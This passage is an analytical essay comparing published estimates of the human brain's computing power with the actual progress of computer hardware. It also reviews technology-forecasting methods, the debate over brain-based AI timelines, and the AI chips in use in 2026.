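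Energy use matters much more for making an artificial brain small and fast than for making it cheap. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts. Its electricity would cost $2 an hour at the price Ho and colleagues give for American industry in 2023, about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the energy per event stays the same, running the machine faster doesn't change the cost of an hour's thinking. At 10 picojoules per event, the machine with a millionfold speed-up would use $100,000 of electricity an hour, but it would do a million hours of thinking in that time, at 10 cents each.

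## How much hardware equals a brain, and how past forecasts fared

Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so any forecast of when hardware will match one depends on an estimate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. The best-known forecasts used figures near the low end. On a generous conversion, Hans Moravec's forecast of cheap hardware has roughly come true, while Ray Kurzweil's is about a hundredfold short. But the most capable AI systems of 2026 run on very large numbers of conventional chips, not on $1,000 machines or artificial neurons.

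Most recent estimates count floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from the retina because neuroscientists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec reasons as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports edges or movement in a small patch of the image.
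2. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes ten million detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The last step is the shakiest. Moravec scales from the retina to the brain by volume, but he also says that the retina has 100 million neurons, and a brain with 86 billion has only 860 times as many. Scaling by neurons would give 860,000 MIPS, over a hundred times less than his estimate. Merkle (1989) scaled by neurons in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*. His estimate for the retina was ten times Moravec's, but his range for the brain was only 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second.

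Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and counted the match as support for his estimate. The support is weak because nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. An estimate ten times higher would have implied an efficiency of 1/300, which sounds about as plausible.

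Kurzweil added estimates based on two more regions. Lloyd Watts, who modelled human hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which suggests about 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum at the University of Texas needed 10^8 calculations per second for 10,000 neurons, which scales up to 10^15 for the whole brain. Kurzweil took the rough agreement between the estimates as support for them, then used 10^16 to be cautious. But all of these regions deal with the senses or movement, and engineers could imitate them early partly because they are unusually regular or well understood. If other parts of the brain need more calculations per neuron, all three estimates are too low for the same reason.

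### Counting signals and modelling neurons

Merkle also tried two methods that don't depend on any one region. He multiplied 10^15 synapses by ten impulses per second to get 10^16 operations per second. Then he worked out how many signals the brain can afford to send. In an axon with an insulating sheath, an impulse jumps between gaps about a millimetre apart. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane that acts as a capacitor of about 9 × 10^-13 farads, charged to 0.11 volts:

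½CV² = ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

If the brain spends 10 watts on signals, it can make at most 2 × 10^15 of these jumps per second. Merkle converted jumps into synapse operations by noting that a person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. A signal can pass through at most 100 synapses in that time and travels about 100 millimetres, so he allowed one synapse per millimetre. His overall range for the brain was 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

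The most careful study is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He gave most weight to estimates of what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to do the same tasks. The answer depends heavily on how complicated a model of a neuron has to be. These are his figures for deciding when 100 billion neurons fire:

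| Model of a neuron | FLOPs per update | Time between updates | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule used in software neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, a simplified spiking neuron | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model with one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
| Software network trained to imitate a detailed neuron | 10 million | 1 ms | about 10^21 |
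| Detailed model of one type of cortical neuron | perhaps 10 billion | 1 ms | perhaps 10^24 |

Carlsmith thinks that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more than the brain's tasks require. Simpler models predict the behaviour of real neurons reasonably well. Software neural networks do complex work with very simple units, and engineers can often replace one simple rule with another without much effect. He doubts that the brain's other signals add much. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each did as much computing as a neuron, they would at most roughly double the total. Many chemical signals are slow and reach whole groups of cells at once.

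Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. The physics of heat gives some support for such an upper bound. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts can erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, so a brain that erased at least one bit per operation could perform at most that many operations per second. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates, and that several said opinions on the subject come partly from gut feeling.

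Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reached much higher figures for emulating a human brain in biological detail in their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They put a network of spiking neurons at 10^18 FLOP/s, although the entries in their table multiply to 10^19. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each small part of every neuron takes 10^22, and adding the cell's chemistry raises that to 10^25.

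Much of the gap between 10^15 and 10^22 therefore comes from a difference in goals. Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to do what a brain does, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimate how much is needed to reproduce one. Kurzweil makes the same distinction, using 10^16 for a machine with human abilities and 10^19 for a copy of a particular person. Drexler's artificial brain in *Engines of Creation* copies a real brain part by part, so the higher figures suit it better. AI Impacts reports that Drexler later estimated less than 10^15 for a machine that only has to be as capable as a person.

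### What a thousandfold error does to a date

A thousandfold error in the estimate is about ten doublings, so it moves the forecast date by about ten times the doubling time. Forecasters also disagree about the doubling time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, found that AI chips' performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. In a separate comparison of older trends, Epoch AI lists doubling times of 2.32 and 4.4 years for computing per dollar.

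| What doubles | Doubling time | Delay from a thousandfold error |
|---|---|---|
| Computer performance in the late 1990s, according to Moravec | 1 year | 10 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| Processor performance per dollar, long-run trend | 2.32 years | 23 years |
| The slowest trend in Epoch AI's comparison | 4.4 years | 44 years |
| Circuit density at TSMC's planned pace | 11 years | 110 years |

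Kurzweil estimated that the same error would cause a delay of eight years, which is shorter than any of these because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed about five years for each factor of ten, or 15 years for a factor of a thousand.

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 spans a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If AI chips' performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent pace, hardware would reach the low and high ends of that range 23 years apart. Going from his 10^15 to the 10^22 needed for a detailed emulation takes 23 doublings, or 40 years. The recent pace is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, and performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

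### What $1,000 and 20 watts buy now

Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. For 16-bit numbers, $1,000 therefore bought at most about 9 × 10^13 operations per second. American prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is about $2,000 today, which buys more than his 10^14.

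The conversion that makes the forecast look good is generous. It uses each chip's peak speed, counts the price of the chip but not the rest of the computer, and treats an arithmetic operation on a specialised chip as equal to an instruction on a general-purpose one. A desktop processor with 16 cores running at 5.7 GHz, each completing four instructions per clock cycle, does about 365 billion instructions per second, roughly 1/270 of Moravec's figure.

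The generous conversion is closer to Moravec's own method. He rated Deep Blue's special chips by the number of ordinary instructions they replaced, and detecting edges in an image is repetitive arithmetic, which AI chips do well. But Sandberg and Bostrom found that the ratio of instructions to floating-point operations varied at least a hundredfold between real computers, so a precise score for the forecast would mean little.

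Moravec was much further off on memory. He allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and expected computers to keep about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes and cost about $26,000 in 2025. That is about 3 gigabytes for $1,000, or roughly 1/30,000 of the memory he allowed. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper, but still far too expensive to provide 100 terabytes for $1,000.

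In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons with 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. Storing the strengths of the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so the program had to regenerate the connections at every step. One second of brain activity took about 50 days to simulate. Estimates in FLOP/s leave out memory limits, and Carlsmith says his figures assume enough memory and fast enough access to it.

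Energy efficiency has improved more steadily. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100 up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. At that rate, a chip using the brain's 20 watts would perform 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range for a brain. If matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip needs about 700 watts and is 36 times less efficient than the brain. Closing that gap would take about five doublings, or ten years at one doubling every two years. That improvement is well within the roughly 207-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated is still possible for conventional processors.

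### Other dated forecasts

Several other forecasts gave both a quantity and a date. The 2025 costs in this table again cover only the chips and are based on 16-bit operations.

| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: a supercomputer with 10^16 calculations per second | Early 2010s | Japan's K computer passed this in 2011 |
| Kurzweil: 10^13 bits of memory for $1,000 | About 2018 | In 2018 it cost around $10,000 |
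| Kurzweil: 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 | About 2020, or 2025 on the plain trend | About $110,000 at the end of 2025 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million | 2019 on one trend, 2042 on another | About $11 million at the end of 2025 |
| Chip industry's 2001 roadmap: 11.5 GHz, then about 29 GHz | 2010 and 2016 | The fastest desktop chips of 2026 reach 5.7 GHz |

Kurzweil moved his forecast of a $1,000 brain from 2025 to 2020, partly because he expected specialised chips to give a thousandfold better value on repetitive work. AI chips are specialised in this way, so the shortfall of about a hundredfold already includes their advantage. He also forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand brains by 2030. If AI chips keep improving at 49% a year, this forecast will miss by a factor of about 16,000.

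Even so, he chose 10^16 to be cautious. With his lower estimate of 10^14, the $1,000 brain arrives at about the date his plain trend gives. Because he gave a hundredfold range of estimates but only one date, people can disagree later about whether his forecast was right.

Sandberg and Bostrom were more open about the uncertainty, and their two dates are 23 years apart because they extrapolated two different trends. For the earlier date, they assumed that supercomputers' computing power per dollar would grow as fast as their total power had. But part of that growth came from adding processors, which costs money. According to Carlsmith, a V100 chip with about 10^14 FLOP/s cost around $10,000 in 2020, so $1 million bought 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the forecast for 2019. At the recent pace, $1 million will buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2032, roughly midway between the two dates.

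The forecast of clock rates is the most instructive failure, because the people who made it knew more about chips than anyone else. The 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, the industry's joint plan, extended a trend that had held for three decades, only a few years before heat stopped clock rates from rising.

### How reliable extrapolation is

Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested several forecasting rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected data on the costs and production of 62 technologies, used only the data up to an earlier year to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The best rule was Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total ever produced doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each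 year, did almost as well. The two rules are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially.

If Wright's law is right that costs fall with cumulative production, neuromorphic chips should get cheaper more slowly than graphics chips, because manufacturers make far fewer of them. Most forecasts for artificial brains use the trend for mass-market chips.

Farmer and François Lafond worked out how forecast errors grow in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using 53 technologies. They treat progress as a steady trend with random shocks that accumulate. In the simplest version, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

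K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from having misjudged the trend.

Suppose K is 0.2 and a forecaster has 20 years of data. The typical error is a factor of 1.6 after five years and about 5.6 after thirty. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, an error of 5.6 times shifts the date it reaches a given level by only five years. A thirty-year forecast of computing per dollar would then be far less uncertain than the estimate of how much computing matches a brain. But the formula assumes that the underlying trend continues, so it doesn't account for a break like the one in clock rates.

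Keeping a trend like Moore's Law steady can also require more and more research. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Their measure of research productivity fell by about 7% a year. An industry can keep increasing its research for a long time if its sales grow, as those of AI chips have, but chip density would grow more slowly if the research stopped growing. The fall in research productivity counts against Kurzweil's expectation that progress speeds itself up.

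### The dispute over brain-based timelines

Even a perfect hardware forecast would not be enough to predict when a machine will think like a person. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computing power is almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. He was mainly criticizing a 2020 study by Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy. Cotra used estimates of the brain's computing power to guess how large a capable AI system would have to be, estimated the computing needed to train it, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

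Yudkowsky mainly objects that brains and AI programs use computing in different ways. An AI program needs less computing as its designers come to understand the problem better. With poor methods, a thousand brains' worth of hardware may not be enough, while a small fraction of one brain's worth may be enough with very good methods. He also objects that biology offers many quantities to compare with, from one brain's activity to all the computing done by evolution. These differ so widely that the choice largely determines the forecast date.

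He cited Moravec as an early example of the mistake, attributing to him a forecast that AI would arrive by 2010. Several readers replied that this misread Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which says a $10 million supercomputer would have the power for a humanlike machine before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. They seem to be right about the text. Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold between that book and his 1998 paper, from 10^13 to 10^14, but kept the date for the $1,000 machine at about 2030.

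Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied more generally that Cotra's method can set rough bounds on the date even if AI doesn't work like a brain. He argued that if training a large enough network by known methods would eventually succeed, better ideas should only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable use of the estimates, but it assumes that known methods would succeed, which is part of the dispute.

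The record supports both sides in part. Los Alamos National Laboratory's Roadrunner supercomputer exceeded 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, enough to match a brain by Carlsmith's best guess, but nobody could have made it think like one. This supports Yudkowsky. But Moravec (1998) points out in *Power and Presence* that AI programs had only about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers became much cheaper, but AI researchers' spending on them fell just as fast, as they moved from $10 million machines to $10,000 workstations. When their computers began to improve in the 1990s, programs that read text and recognised speech started to work well. The same thing happened on a far larger scale after 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips.

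Hardware therefore seems to have limited AI, even though we can't tell from estimates of the brain's computing power where the limit lies. One reason is that running a system takes much less computing than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A forecast based on the power of a single brain covers only the computing needed to run a system.

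### The chips behind the AI of 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 run on graphics chips and other chips designed to multiply and add large tables of numbers. OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia's chips for its GPT models. Google uses its own chips, called TPUs, for Gemini, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon for Claude. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that its Trainium2 chip is largely sold out and that Trainium3 has begun shipping.

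Epoch AI's figures on chip value cover 24 types of AI chip, none of them neuromorphic. Buyers spent about $60 billion on these chips in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia received about 80% of that, and more than half of the total was for one product, the GB300.

Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second, so these TPUs have the computing power of 2 million brains by Carlsmith's best guess, 2,000 by Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking network, and a fifth of one brain by their figure for a detailed electrical model.

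Moravec foresaw part of this arrangement. He expected large computers at a factory to train programs, which the makers would then copy into many cheap machines. But he thought AI would have to wait until hardware was cheap, because nobody would spend heavily on the large computers. He asked why anyone would use a scarce $20 million computer to create a single artificial person, since real people were plentiful and cheap. His forecast of the price of computing was roughly right, but companies bought far more computing than he expected.

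That spending explains most of the recent growth. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose about 16-fold after inflation, and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Together they raised the computing power sold per quarter about 40-fold.

Smaller transistors account for only part of the improvement in the chips themselves. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 of 2016, at 5.5 times the price. It has about 14 times as many transistors (208 billion against 15.3 billion), but they are only about five times as densely packed, so the chip also uses more silicon. The remaining factor of about 15 in performance comes mostly from circuits that do more arithmetic per transistor, including circuits for less precise numbers.

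Conventional chips also do well on energy, which is supposed to be the strength of neuromorphic chips. At its peak, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation. Hala Point, by the earlier estimate, uses about 1,000 picojoules for each spike that reaches a synapse. The comparison is unfair to Hala Point, because its figure includes idle circuits while the H100's assumes the chip is always fully busy. But it helps explain why AI companies have felt little need to switch to neuromorphic chips.

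Capable AI has therefore arrived without the third step of the argument, in which artificial neurons share the gains from smaller transistors. This doesn't contradict Moravec, who planned to use ordinary computers all along, or Drexler, who was describing what molecular manufacturing could build. But it weakens the case for expecting miniature neuron circuits to be the main route to intelligent machines, because a different route has already received most of the money and produced most of the results. That route doesn't lead to small machines. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but demand for computing grows faster, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the record for the power capacity of a single data centre has been doubling every ten months.
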